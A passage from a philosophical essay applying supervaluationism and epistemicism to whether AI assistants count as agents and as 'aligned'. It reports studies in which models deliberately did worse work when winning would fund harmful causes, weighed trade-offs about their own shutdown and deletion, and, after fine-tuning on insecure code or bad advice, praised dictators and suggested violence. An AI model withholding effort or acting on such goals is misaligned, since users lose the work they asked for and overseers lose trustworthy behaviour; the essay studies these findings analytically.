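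A conscientious translator might also do equally good work whatever the sponsor's cause, so the result would mean little if the models had already been doing their best. But they had not been, since the judges preferred their work 76.8 per cent of the time when Zhou and Ackerman urged them to try hard. This effect was reliable in 25 of the 28 combinations. The models also did worse work when winning would fund something harmful. The consequences of their work therefore had some influence on its quality, but the models' own rankings did not predict that influence.

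Other studies found preferences that change with the setting. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) draws on more than 1.2 million choices by five models in five deployment contexts. The models' rankings of 50 outcomes stayed mostly the same across contexts, but the rates at which they would trade one outcome for another changed by large factors. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) tested 30 models on choices between short-term and long-term rewards, and several model families often reversed their choice when the two options swapped places. In *Beyond Mimicry*, Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck (2025) asked eight models about trade-offs involving topics such as shutdown and deletion. In 47.9 per cent of model-topic combinations, the choices depended reliably on how much was at stake, but unstable switching was almost as common.

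*Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) provides weaker evidence. It asked two older assistants to predict the emoji that went with a tweet, repeating each query five times, and they gave inconsistent answers to over half the queries. But people may also hesitate between two emojis without lacking goals.

Better experiments will answer some of these questions. But even if we knew all the answers, we could still disagree about whether an assistant had goals, and this disagreement would be about what the word "goals" means.

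### Four readings of "agent"

Bent (2025), in *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition*, describes how researchers have used the word in incompatible ways for decades. Four readings cover much of the range:

- **Percepts and actions.** An agent is anything that takes input from its surroundings and responds with actions. Bent finds a definition of roughly this kind in a 1999 textbook.
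- **Prediction.** An agent is anything whose behaviour we can best predict by ascribing goals to it. This is close to Dennett's view.
- **Outcomes.** An agent is anything that represents possible outcomes and selects among them. Bent's own minimum requirements include planning in several steps and a lasting record of the state of the environment, and they exclude basic chatbots.
- **Self-maintenance.** An agent is anything that keeps itself going. The model here is the bacterium that swims towards food, an example used in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency* by Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore (2025).

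The evidence above suggests the following verdicts.

| Reading | Text predictor | Chat assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Percepts and actions | Agent | Agent |
| Prediction | Not an agent; knowing what text usually comes next is more useful than ascribing a goal | Agent if the goals only have to predict its choices, but not if they also have to predict how well it works |
| Outcomes | Not an agent | Unclear; it has an internal pattern that affects its choices, but this may not represent outcomes |
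| Self-maintenance | Not an agent | Not an agent |

Some philosophers would dispute these verdicts. Formosa and colleagues think that the goals of today's AI systems are "more apparent than real", because the systems are bound by objectives that people gave them. *Is the 'Agent' Paradigm a Limiting Framework for Next-Generation Intelligent Systems?* (Gardner and Baulin, 2025) calls language-model agents a "facade" and reserves full agency for self-maintaining systems, which at present are arguably only organisms. *Understanding Large Language Models through the Lens of Artificial Agency* (Van Lier, 2023) argues that a chatbot and its user write a text together, so the two of them together are the agent that produces it.

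The four readings are not yet exact, because "best predict" doesn't specify how much behaviour the goals must predict, or how well. We could require that a system's goals predict 90 per cent of its choices, or 95 per cent, or that they also predict the quality of its work. Each such rule is a precisification, a way of making "agent" exact that respects its clear cases. For a supervaluationist, the assistant is a borderline case because it is an agent on some precisifications and not on others.

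### Truth on every precisification

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits the first version of supervaluationism to Henry Mehlberg in 1958, but the standard account is Kit Fine's *Vagueness, Truth and Logic* (1975). Fine called vagueness a "deficiency of meaning" (quoted in *Old and new approaches to the Sorites paradox*, 2017). Our use of "agent" settles the clear cases and leaves the others open. A precisification is one way of completing the word's meaning. A statement is supertrue if it is true on all precisifications and superfalse if it is false on all of them. A statement that is true on some and false on others, such as "The assistant is an agent", is neither true nor false, and philosophers say it falls into a truth-value gap.

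Fine makes all the words of the language exact together, rather than one at a time. This preserves the penumbral connections that caused trouble for degree theories. Since "aligned" means "is an agent and has the wanted goals", where a precisification draws the line for "aligned" must fit where it draws the line for "agent". "If it is aligned, it is an agent" is therefore true on every precisification, and so is "either it isn't aligned or it is an agent", which was only half true of mouse 50 by the usual rules for degrees.

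For the four test sentences, suppose that the developer wants the assistant to be helpful and harmless, and that the assistant has exactly these goals, so far as it has any.

| Sentence | If the assistant counts as an agent | If it doesn't | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| It is aligned | True | False | Neither true nor false |
| It is aligned or not aligned | True | True | Supertrue |
| It is aligned or misaligned | True | False | Neither true nor false |
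| It is neither aligned nor misaligned | False | True | Neither true nor false |

The last row matters most for how people talk about such systems. As with the delivery robot, "neither aligned nor misaligned" implies that the assistant is not an agent. It is therefore false on the precisifications that make the assistant an agent, and a supervaluationist can't assert it. She can say only that neither verdict is determinately true, where "determinately" means "on every precisification". If *D* stands for "determinately", she accepts the first of these and not the second:

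- ¬*D*(it is aligned) ∧ ¬*D*(it is misaligned)
- ¬(it is aligned) ∧ ¬(it is misaligned)

In reality, it may also be unclear whether an assistant's goals match what its developers want. The models that Wang and colleagues tested preferred questions where an answer could be very helpful and avoided those with a high risk of harm, as their developers presumably want. But they also avoided questions where an honest answer would be unwelcome. If it is unclear both whether a model is an agent and whether its goals match, "it is aligned" and "it is misaligned" are each neither true nor false. "It is aligned and misaligned" is still superfalse, because no precisification makes the model both, whereas the usual degree theory made this contradiction half true.

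#### Why not count the precisifications?

Requiring every precisification to agree may seem too strict. Perhaps a statement should count as true if most of them make it true. List, Egré and Dietrich (2026), in *Supervaluationism about vagueness and indeterminacy*, treat this as a problem about combining judgments, like those of a court or committee, and show what can go wrong. Here is their example, adapted to a model that is unclear in both respects:

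| | It is an agent | Any goals it has are the wanted ones | It is aligned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precisification 1 | True | True | True |
| Precisification 2 | True | False | False |
| Precisification 3 | False | True | False |
| Majority | True | True | False |

If the majority of precisifications decides what is true, the model is an agent and any goals it has are the wanted ones, yet it isn't aligned, which is a contradiction. List and colleagues prove that the supervaluationist rule is the only one that meets five conditions. The rule must work for every possible pattern of verdicts, and whatever follows logically from true statements must also be true. If all the precisifications give the same verdicts, the rule must give those verdicts too. Whether a statement is true overall must depend only on the verdicts about that statement, and every precisification must be able to affect the result.

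Critics usually reject the condition that each statement depends only on its own verdicts. They think the truth of an "or" statement should depend on the truth of its parts, so if "it is aligned" and "it is not aligned" are neither true nor false, "it is aligned or not aligned" should also be neither. Strong Kleene logic works this way, and in it all four test sentences are neither true nor false. This matches the pattern for degrees of one half and has the same problem. The supervaluationist, by contrast, can explain why people who hesitate over "it is aligned" readily accept "it is aligned or not aligned".

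The supervaluationist finds it harder to explain why people are tempted to say that the model is "neither aligned nor misaligned". A rival theory, subvaluationism, counts a statement as true if it is true on at least one precisification, and as false if it is false on at least one. The tempting sentence and "it is aligned" are then both true and false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions experiments suggesting that people say "both" about as readily as "neither" in borderline cases. This gives subvaluationism some support, but few people would want an evaluator to report that a model both is and isn't aligned.

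### When there are no goals at all

"Neither aligned nor misaligned" is supertrue of a stone, which is not an agent on any acceptable precisification. Nothing about its status is unclear.

A question about the stone can still lack a true answer. If someone asks whether the stone's goals are the ones its owner wants, both "yes" and "no" seem to assume that it has goals. Philosophers call such an assumption a presupposition. A standard example is "the present king of France is bald". On one common view, this sentence is neither true nor false, because France has no king.

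Making words more exact can close a gap produced by vagueness, but not this one, which has a different source. If we stipulate that a system is an agent when its goals predict 90 per cent of its choices, "the assistant is an agent" becomes true or false. No such stipulation about "bald" or "king" gives France a king, and no acceptable one about "goal" gives the stone a goal. We should reject the question about the stone and respond to the one about the assistant by explaining what is unclear.

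Like the stone, the text predictor may be determinately not an agent. It is an agent only on the reading that requires nothing beyond percepts and actions. If that reading is too broad to be acceptable, the text predictor is not an agent on any acceptable reading, and "neither aligned nor misaligned" is supertrue of it. The sentence is then literally true of the system before the further training, but we can no longer assert it afterwards.

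The working definition makes having goals part of what "aligned" means. If "aligned" instead presupposed goals, the two kinds of gap would combine. "The assistant is aligned" would be true on the precisifications that make it an agent, and neither true nor false on the others. "It is aligned or not aligned" might then not be supertrue either, because on some precisifications both halves would presuppose goals that the assistant lacks.

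People also say "neither" for a third reason. Wang and colleagues describe many of the preferences they found as neither "aligned" nor "misaligned", because these preferences neither directly promote human objectives nor conflict with human flourishing. Here "neither" describes a middle ground between two kinds of preference, which implies that the models have preferences, whereas in the working definition it implies that they are not agents.

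### A last non-agent that is no machine in particular

Supervaluationists have to accept that the row of 6,001 heating controllers has a last non-agent, even though no particular machine is the last non-agent on every permissible precisification. Suppose each permissible precisification draws the line for "agent" at a different place, and the last non-agent can be any machine from 2,000 to 4,000. Every precisification then has a last non-agent, followed immediately by an agent, so "some machine is the last non-agent in the row" is supertrue. But "machine 2,413 is the last non-agent" is true on only one precisification, and no such statement about any other machine is true on all of them.

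Supervaluationism answers the sorites argument by rejecting its induction step, "if any machine is not an agent, neither is the next". This step is false on every precisification, because each one draws a line somewhere. But no conditional about two particular neighbours is false on every precisification, so we won't find the mistake by checking one pair at a time.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy questions whether this solution is honest. The supervaluationist asserts that there is a last non-agent, then adds that she doesn't mean there really is a sharp boundary, so a listener may wonder what she did assert. The encyclopedia compares her to Peter Unger, who thought it useful to talk about children even though he held that, strictly speaking, there are none.

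A supervaluationist can reply that her critics confuse two claims:

- *D*(for some *n*, machine *n* is the last non-agent)
- For some *n*, *D*(machine *n* is the last non-agent)

She accepts the first and rejects the second, which is the one that sounds absurd. Other statements have a similar structure. If a woman promises to lend a friend one of her novels, she has promised some novel but no particular one. This makes it easier to see how "some" can be true without a true instance. But it is not a full defence, because a promise leaves a choice for later, whereas nobody will ever choose a last non-agent. The verity theory had a milder form of the same problem.

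### Truth and inference

We normally assume that a sentence is true if and only if things are as it describes. The logician Alfred Tarski made this a test for any account of truth: "*S*" is true if and only if *S*. Supertruth doesn't pass. Let *A* be "the assistant is an agent":

1. *A* or not *A*.
2. If *A*, then "*A*" is true.
3. If not *A*, then "not *A*" is true.
4. Therefore "*A*" is true or "not *A*" is true.

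The supervaluationist accepts the first line, and the next two are instances of Tarski's principle. If "true" means "supertrue", the conclusion is that one of the sentences "the assistant is an agent" and "the assistant is not an agent" is true on every precisification. There would then be no truth-value gap, but neither sentence is true on every precisification.

One way out is to say that the ordinary word "true" is vague too. On each precisification, "the assistant is an agent" is true exactly if the assistant is an agent, so Tarski's principle holds on all of them. The conclusion is then harmless, since it is another "or" statement that is supertrue although neither half is. But supertruth is then only determinate truth, not truth itself, and supervaluationists must give up the claim that borderline statements are neither true nor false. They can still say that these statements are neither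 determinately true nor determinately false.

Others, such as Keefe, keep the slogan that truth is supertruth, according to *Old and new approaches to the Sorites paradox*. They can infer "'*A*' is true" from *A*, because whenever *A* is supertrue, "'*A*' is true" is supertrue too. But they must reject the conditional "if *A*, then '*A*' is true", which fails for borderline cases.

This has consequences for logic. In classical logic, if we can infer *Q* from *P*, we can also assert "if *P*, then *Q*", a rule called conditional proof. We can also infer "not *P*" from "not *Q*", which is contraposition. Suppose that a valid inference is one that never leads from a supertrue premise to a conclusion that isn't supertrue. Then we can infer *DA* from *A*, because if *A* is true on every precisification, it is determinately true. But neither of the classical rules works:

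- By conditional proof, we could assert "if the assistant is an agent, it is determinately an agent". On a precisification that makes the assistant an agent, the first part is true and the second is false.
- By contraposition, we could infer "the assistant is not an agent" from "the assistant is not determinately an agent". The premise is supertrue and the conclusion isn't.

The second failure is the mistake of concluding that the assistant is neither aligned nor misaligned because it is neither determinately aligned nor determinately misaligned. The supervaluationist can explain why this is tempting, since the step from "aligned" to "determinately aligned" is valid, and contraposing a valid step is usually safe.

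The encyclopedia notes that she must also give up reductio ad absurdum, the rule that lets us deny any assumption that leads to a contradiction. "The assistant is an agent but not determinately one" leads to a contradiction, since we can infer from its first half that the assistant is determinately an agent. But we can't deny it, because it is true on some precisifications.

The supervaluationist can reply that the classical rules fail only when we use "determinately" or an equivalent word. Reasoning about heating controllers in ordinary vocabulary stays classical, which is an advantage over most other theories of vagueness. Alternatively, she can count an inference as valid only if it preserves truth on each precisification separately. This restores all the classical rules, but we can no longer infer "determinately an agent" from "an agent". The second option seems better for anyone who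 accepts that ordinary truth isn't supertruth.

### Which precisifications are permissible?

We supposed that the last non-agent could be any machine from 2,000 to 4,000. Machine 2,000 is then determinately not an agent, while machine 2,001 is a borderline case. Degree theorists faced the same kind of sharp boundary between clear and borderline cases. Philosophers call this problem higher-order vagueness, because there seem to be borderline cases of being a borderline case. The problem comes from the word "permissible", because our use of "agent" doesn't determine exactly which precisifications respect that use.

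A supervaluationist can treat "permissible" like any other vague word. On one way of making it exact, the last non-agent could be any machine from 1,990 to 4,010, and on another, any machine from 2,010 to 3,990. "Machine 2,000 is determinately not an agent" is false on the first and true on the second, so it is neither true nor false. The boundary between clear and borderline cases is then blurred, as it should be. But the same question arises about which ways of making "permissible" exact are permissible, and she can only repeat the answer, so she can never describe vagueness in exact terms. If a theory of vagueness has to explain vague language in exact language, supervaluationism fails, but a theory stated in vague words can still be true and informative.

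Some philosophers deny that there is higher-order vagueness, pointing out that speakers don't talk about borderline borderline cases. Defenders of higher-order vagueness answer that we rarely iterate "know" either, because it is confusing, although "she knows that he knows" is meaningful. An evaluator who is unsure whether to class a model as a clear agent or a borderline one also seems to face a borderline borderline case.

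Fine has since changed his mind. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he argued in 2020 that nothing is a borderline case on its own. A person judging each controller in the row in turn has to suspend judgment somewhere, but there is no particular controller about which she has to suspend it. Fine still thinks that the law of excluded middle is undeniable for any one machine, but he now denies the long "and" statement that each machine in the row is or isn't an agent, because it implies a sharp boundary. Timothy Williamson, an epistemicist, objects that the resulting logic rules out too many harmless inferences. If Fine is right, it makes little sense to call the chat assistant a borderline agent without saying which range of systems we are comparing it with. We would also need to replace the supervaluationist account of the test sentences, since it starts from a single borderline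 system.

### One concept or several

Supervaluationism is about a single unsettled concept, but "agent" may have several meanings. If the four readings are different meanings, we should ask speakers which one they intend before discussing whether what they said was true. A nineteenth-century New York case described by List and colleagues shows the difference. The dispute was over whether a fee on fish oil applied to whale oil. The fee was due if "fish" covered all sea creatures, but not if it excluded mammals. The supervaluationist rule implies that "whale oil is fish oil" is neither true nor false, but once we know which meaning the speaker intends, the sentence is plainly one or the other.

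List and colleagues stress that their mathematics applies to both ambiguity and vagueness. The philosopher David Lewis described vagueness as a kind of extreme ambiguity, with very many exact meanings that closely resemble one another. But "true on every meaning" is a strange sort of truth for an ambiguous sentence, since a speaker usually intends only one.

One test is whether a word can have two readings in a single sentence. We can say that someone walked along the bank of a river on her way to the bank, because "bank" is ambiguous. Vague words are hard to use this way. "Either it is an autograph or it is not an autograph" is guaranteed to be true only if we draw the same line for "autograph" both times, and listeners assume we do. "Agent" seems to allow two readings. A researcher could say, without contradicting herself, that most of the agents in her software library are not really agents.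 Bent describes two papers at the same conference, one about language models that make medical decisions together and one about programs trained to play hide and seek. Both are about "agents", but their authors have different things in mind.

Precisifications of one concept must also agree about its clear cases, which provides a second test. Bent quotes the AI researcher Andrew Ng, who describes a "gray zone" between a model that is prompted once, which is clearly not an agent, and a system that plans, uses tools and works through many steps, which clearly is. The percepts-and-actions reading counts the model prompted once as an agent. It would also come close to counting an earthquake, which van Lier notes is an agent on one influential definition because it affects its environment. The self-maintenance reading excludes the multi-step system. By Ng's clear cases, neither reading is a permissible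 precisification, and they are better regarded as separate meanings.

The readings based on prediction and outcomes are harder to separate. Both can fit Ng's clear cases, and if a system represents outcomes and selects among them, ascribing goals to it will usually be the best way to predict its behaviour. The readings might be two ways of completing a single concept, or two closely related concepts that most speakers have never had to distinguish.

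Even if they are two concepts, both are vague, so supervaluationism still applies to each. Two evaluators who agree on the prediction reading may disagree about whether a goal also has to affect how well an assistant works.

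## Successive versions of a model in training: epistemicism

Epistemicists think that a vague word has a sharp boundary, though we cannot know where it lies. Even a statement about a borderline case is therefore either true or false, as the principle of bivalence requires of all statements. When two evaluators disagree about whether a borderline assistant is aligned, an epistemicist thinks that one of them is right, though neither can know which. A supervaluationist will usually say that neither has said anything true.

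A model in training is a good test of epistemicism. Developers save copies of the model as it trains, and these copies form a real series of small changes, unlike the row of heating controllers, which we had to make up. In the most useful examples, a well-behaved language model becomes a badly behaved one, either gradually or suddenly.

### Emergent misalignment

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, OpenAI's chat model, on 6,000 examples of insecure code. (Fine-tuning is further training on a small, specialised set of examples.) *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf 2026) recounts that a model trained in this way begins to praise dictators and recommend crimes in answer to questions unrelated to code. Betley and colleagues called this effect emergent misalignment. It largely disappeared when they presented the same code as material for a security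 course.

Researchers usually measure it by asking open-ended questions and having another language model score each answer from 0 to 100, once for alignment and once for coherence. An answer counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and is reasonably coherent. Betley and colleagues found that 20 per cent of answers to eight questions were misaligned, but only 6 per cent of answers to a set of 48. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, point out that Betley and colleagues fixed the 48 questions in advance but picked the eight afterwards because the answers were interesting.

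Training on bad advice has a similar effect. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reports on three fine-tuned models that were each asked 168 questions, eight times per question. The share of misaligned answers was 26.8 per cent after training on bad medical advice, 34.5 per cent after risky financial advice and 27.3 per cent after advice on extreme sports. These figures depend heavily on the questions, so we can't compare them directly with those of Betley and colleagues.

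Because the researchers wanted their models to go wrong, this section treats the ordinary users of such a model as its principals. It also assumes that the model is an agent throughout training, so that only the match between its goals and its users' wishes is unclear. The studies measured the models' answers rather than their goals. The results therefore apply directly if alignment is defined by behaviour, but under the working definition they are only evidence about whether a model is aligned.

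### Was the change gradual or abrupt?

Schreiber and Goldstein followed the change in 12 open models. They trained each on 5,400 examples of insecure code in 43 steps, and trained a copy on secure code for comparison. Every few steps they saved a version and had it complete 240 sentences, three times each. One sentence began "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would". The copy of one model trained on secure code wrote that it would end the friendship, while the copy trained on insecure code wrote that it would track the person down with a gun. A separate language model scored the completions from 0 to 10.

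In one run, DeepSeek-V3.1, the largest of the models, scored about as well as its secure-code copy until step 8, and then its scores fell sharply. By then it had learned 93 per cent of the coding task, so it could write insecure code before it became broadly misaligned. Only two of the 12 models became misaligned in both runs. Training on reckless medical advice affected all 12 and did so earlier, at 39 per cent progress on average.

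The scoring method can make a steady change look like a jump. Suppose that all of a model's answers start with an alignment score of 45 and lose a point at each training step. The share of answers below 30 stays at zero for 15 steps and then jumps to 100 per cent, although the answers worsen at a constant rate. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) raise this worry about emergent misalignment in *An Emergent Mirage*, following a 2023 argument by Schaeffer and colleagues about the sudden appearance of new abilities in language models. The scoring method is a less likely explanation of DeepSeek's decline, because Schreiber and Goldstein averaged the scores instead of counting those below a threshold.

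Rao and colleagues trained a smaller model, Qwen2.5-14B, on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. Turner and colleagues had reported a sharp transition inside a model, in which the direction that training moved its parameters suddenly turned. Rao and colleagues saw such a turn at step 200 of the first phase, but it did not coincide with a change in the model's answers or recur in the later phases. Their model also seemed to recover after only 40 examples of safe advice, but this rapid recovery largely disappeared once they made the safe answers as short as the risky ones.

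Nadaf used a continuous measure that compares the probability a model gives to a misaligned answer with the probability it gives to an aligned one. Nadaf calculated that the first training step on insecure code moves this measure towards misaligned answers. After 375 steps, only 1.8 to 5.2 per cent of the answers the model wrote were misaligned. But training on harmless chat also moves the measure towards misaligned answers, so the early movement is poor evidence of early misalignment.

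In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) varied the proportion of bad data instead of the number of steps. Misaligned answers appeared in their tests once 25 per cent of the health advice was bad or 75 per cent of the code was insecure. At 5 per cent, the tests found no misaligned answers, but a pattern of internal activity that they call the "toxic persona" was already much stronger. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) compared how well models had learned a bad task with how misaligned they had become. In most cases, misalignment rose smoothly as the logarithm of the training error fell, though with some fluctuations.

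Only some runs therefore seem to contain an abrupt change, and whether one appears can depend on what the researchers measure. Epistemicists do not need to settle whether the change is abrupt, because they think "aligned" has a sharp boundary either way.

### A last aligned version

In this example, the versions of one model are numbered from 0, before fine-tuning, to 43, at the end. Version 0 is aligned, version 43 is not, and the model only gets worse. Classical logic then implies that there is a last aligned version. Supervaluationists agree, but add that no version is determinately the last aligned one. Epistemicists, of whom Timothy Williamson is the best known, hold that one particular version is. If it is version 17, then the training step from version 17 to version 18 made the model no longer aligned, although the two versions may give almost identical answers.

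The argument shows that such a version exists without identifying it. Intuitionist mathematicians reject such proofs, accepting that something exists only if the proof provides a way to find an example. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes how philosophers have applied this idea to vagueness. An intuitionist can deny that every small step preserves alignment without accepting that one particular step destroys it. To do so, she has to give up the classical rule that a statement follows from the denial of its denial.

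Epistemicists keep that rule, and they can explain why each step seems harmless. If the boundary is equally likely to be in any of 40 places, each place has a probability of only 2.5 per cent. We normally ignore such small probabilities, but if we round all of them down to zero, we contradict our belief that the boundary is somewhere. The arithmetic is the same as for Edgington's verities, but these numbers are ordinary probabilities about a hidden fact. A hedged claim such as "The last aligned version is somewhere from version 10 to version 30" is much safer to assert than any claim that names a single version as the last, because each added possibility makes the claim more likely to be true.

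### Why nobody can know which version it is

Williamson's explanation of our ignorance, in *Vagueness* (1994), relies on what he calls margin-for-error principles. For our series, the principle is:

- If someone knows that version *n* is aligned, then version *n*+1 is aligned.

The idea is that knowledge can't depend on luck. Someone who judges by eye that a hall contains at least 200 people doesn't know this if there are exactly 200, because she would have made the same judgment about 199. The ignorance follows in four steps:

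1. Version 17 is aligned and version 18 is not.
2. Suppose that someone knows that version 17 is aligned.
3. By the principle, version 18 is aligned.
4. This contradicts line 1, so nobody knows that version 17 is aligned.

To know that version 17 is the *last* aligned version, a person would have to know that it is aligned. The same argument works whichever version we put in line 1, so nobody knows where the boundary is.

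An evaluator could not escape this by studying the model more closely. Even if she had read every answer that version 17 would ever give, her judgment would still involve luck about the word "aligned". On Williamson's view, the boundary depends on how a great many speakers use the word. If they had used it slightly differently, the boundary might have been one version earlier, and she would probably have judged version 17 the same way and been wrong. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he compares the boundary to long-term weather, which tiny causes can change, though this comparison leaves open whether enough information about usage could reveal the boundary.

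The margin-for-error principle resembles the induction step of the sorites argument but is weaker. If someone knows that version 0 is aligned, the principle implies that version 1 is aligned. To conclude that version 2 is aligned, we would also need the premise that someone *knows* that version 1 is aligned, which the principle does not imply.

The margin may be wider than one version. Suppose nobody can know that a version is aligned unless the next five are aligned too, and nobody can know that a version is not aligned unless the previous five are also not aligned. If version 17 is the last aligned one, the borderline cases are versions 13 to 17, which are aligned, and versions 18 to 22, which are not, because nobody can know whether any of these ten is aligned.

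Epistemicists can explain higher-order vagueness in the same way. Version 12 is the last version that anyone can know is aligned. If knowing what we can know also requires a margin of five, nobody can know that versions 8 to 12 are knowably aligned, so the start of the borderline region is as hard to find as the boundary itself.

All of this explains why we would be ignorant of a boundary if there were one, but it is not a reason to believe that there is one. Epistemicists base that belief on classical logic and the difficulties of rival theories.

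### Categories that move when we test them

Baumgaertner's *Vagueness Intuitions and the Mobility of Cognitive Sortals* gives a different explanation of why we fail to find boundaries. He objects that ignorance can't fully explain the failure, because people looking at a row of colours from orange to red can't even form a stable *belief* about where orange ends. He suggests that our categories adapt to the cases we classify, so looking for a boundary can move it.

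A reviewer might accept a version as aligned if its share of misaligned answers is at most one percentage point above the highest share she has accepted so far. If that highest share is 3 per cent, her boundary is at 4 per cent. Accepting a version with 4 per cent moves the boundary to 5 per cent, so she then accepts a version with 5 per cent too. She has a sharp boundary at every moment, but she never finds two versions one point apart that she classifies differently.

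She would have found a boundary if the versions had been further apart. After accepting one with 3 per cent, she would have rejected one with 8 per cent. Baumgaertner proves a general result, the Bounded Precision Theorem. If the cases are *k* apart, and classifying a case near the boundary moves the boundary by at least *k*, nobody can locate the boundary to within *k*.

The reviewer need not end up accepting every version, because in Baumgaertner's model a competing category can expand as well, so a reviewer who starts with clearly misaligned versions would push the boundary back the other way. This fits Diana Raffman's observation, which Baumgaertner cites, that people who go through a row of colour patches from red to orange switch words at a different place from people who go from orange to red.

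The theorem doesn't apply to a category whose boundary never moves. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (Nghiem, Ho and colleagues, 2026) scored 13 versions from each training run and labelled a version "dangerous" if more than 6 per cent of its answers were misaligned. Anyone can find the boundary of this "dangerous" category as precisely as the measurements allow, because classifying one version has no effect on the next. A fixed automated judge also differs from the reviewer if it scores every answer separately.

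Baumgaertner shows that failing to find a boundary is weak evidence that there is none. This helps epistemicists but does not establish their theory. His boundaries are in how one person classifies things at one time, while Williamson's separates the versions to which "aligned" truly applies from the rest. Baumgaertner does not claim that vague words have sharp boundaries.

### The test sentences

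The four test sentences were about a borderline agent whose goals, so far as it has any, are the ones we want. We are supposing that a half-trained version of our model, by contrast, is clearly an agent, and we are unsure only about its goals. Epistemicism gives different results for the two cases.

| Sentence | Borderline agent with the wanted goals | Clear agent whose goals may not match |
|---|---|---|
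| It is aligned | True or false; nobody can know which | True or false; nobody can know which |
| It is aligned or not aligned | True | True |
| It is aligned or misaligned | True or false; nobody can know which | True |
| It is neither aligned nor misaligned | True or false; nobody can know which | False |

An evaluator who calls a half-trained version "neither aligned nor misaligned" is therefore wrong, however unclear the case is. If she says the same about a borderline agent such as the delivery robot, she may be right, but only by luck. In both cases she can say that nobody knows whether the system is aligned.

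The table is like the supervaluationist's, with "nobody can know which" in place of "neither true nor false". But epistemicists don't have to give up contraposition or conditional proof, or say that truth violates Tarski's principle. For them "it is aligned" doesn't imply "someone can know that it is aligned", so they aren't tempted to infer that a version is not aligned because nobody can know that it is. Their logic is simpler, but they have to accept sharp boundaries that most people find incredible.

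### Hidden boundaries and measured ones

The sharp fall in DeepSeek's scores after step 8 is not evidence for epistemicism, because researchers found it by measurement and could locate it more exactly by saving a version after every step and collecting more answers. The boundary that epistemicists posit would exist even if every score changed smoothly, and no test of the model would reveal it.

A measured change is a boundary of "aligned" only if the word's meaning makes it one, and several changes are candidates. In the run where DeepSeek's alignment scores were safe until step 8, its results on a test of truthfulness held up until step 12. In one run of another large model, Qwen3-235B, the corresponding steps were 12 and 36. The earlier change is the relevant one if alignment requires truthfulness as well as harmlessness; the later one would be relevant if alignment were only about truthfulness,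 but nobody believes that.

There is also a reason to put the boundary before all of these steps. By step 8, DeepSeek had learned to write insecure code, and people who ask for working software don't want hidden security holes in it. They could reasonably say that the model stopped being aligned with them as soon as it began to aim to write such code, well before it threatened anyone.

Even the figure of 8 depends partly on method. Schreiber and Goldstein defined the last safe version as the latest one with no statistically significant loss of alignment compared with its secure-code copy. With more answers per version, they could have detected a smaller loss, perhaps at an earlier step. Their definition is a sensible way to decide when to stop training, but the meaning of "aligned" presumably doesn't change with the size of the sample.

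### What could fix the boundary of a young word?

Many philosophers grant that vague words could have sharp boundaries but think it would be a miracle if they did, since nobody has decided how many grains make a heap. Williamson answers that countless uses of a word together fix a boundary that no individual chose.

It is harder to believe that usage has given "aligned" an exact boundary, because it is a young technical term. The people who use it disagree about whether it is about goals or behaviour, and about whose wishes count. Their use may be too sparse and inconsistent to determine a boundary between versions 17 and 18. An epistemicist can reply that we should settle on one definition before asking about vagueness, and that the working definition uses much older words, such as "want" and "goal". Centuries of talk about people and animals may have given these words exact boundaries.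 But speakers have only recently begun to apply them to language models, and it isn't obvious why the way they talk about animals should settle whether a partly trained model has a certain goal.

A better reply is that use doesn't have to fix a word's boundary by itself. If the world contains a natural boundary near where speakers apply a word, the word may refer to that boundary even if they know nothing about it. People talked about gold long before anyone knew what distinguished it from other yellow metals. Perhaps "misaligned" similarly refers to some real internal condition of a model.

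The work on emergent misalignment gives this idea some support. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI made the original GPT-4o misaligned by strengthening the toxic persona pattern, and they reduced misalignment in models they had fine-tuned on bad data by weakening it. The pattern's strength also separated every misaligned model they examined from every aligned one. Nadaf found a related internal structure in Qwen2.5-14B before any harmful fine-tuning. Removing it throughout training reduced the share of misaligned answers from 27.7 per cent to zero, and adding it to the original model made up to 45.4 per cent of answers misaligned.

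However, the structure may differ between kinds of bad training. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) compared the internal directions associated with misalignment in differently trained versions of a model called Olmo. On a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated, the similarity was 0.77 between the directions for medical and financial advice, but −0.04 between those for medical advice and insecure code. Removing the insecure-code direction from the medical-advice model made it more misaligned. Li and colleagues also found that a model misbehaved more on questions that resembled its training data, which suggests a tendency that varies from question to question rather than a single internal switch.

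Even a common structure would not be enough, because a natural kind of misbehaviour need not have a natural boundary. In Nadaf's experiment, the share of misaligned answers grew with the strength of the added pattern, so someone would still have to choose the strength at which a model counts as misaligned. The toxic persona also produces answers like those of a comically evil character, but "misaligned" should apply as well to a model that stays polite while pursuing goals nobody wants.

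#### The default rule

If neither use nor nature settles whether a word applies, epistemicists can use a default rule. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes to Williamson the rule that a statement is false if nothing makes it true. If nothing makes it true that the delivery robot is an agent, then by this rule it is false that the robot is an agent, so the robot is neither aligned nor misaligned. Many people are inclined to say "neither aligned nor misaligned" about borderline agents, and this would then be literally true.

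But the rule is much less helpful when a system is clearly an agent and its goals may not match its users' wishes. If nothing makes it true that version 18 has the goals its users want, the rule makes that statement false, so the model is misaligned. If nothing makes it true that version 18 has goals its users don't want either, the rule makes that statement false too, so the model is aligned. The rule therefore needs a way of deciding which of two opposite statements is false by default. For agency there is a natural choice, since "is an agent" attributes something to a machine and "is not an agent" does not. It is less clear whether a match or a mismatch between goals and wishes should be the default.

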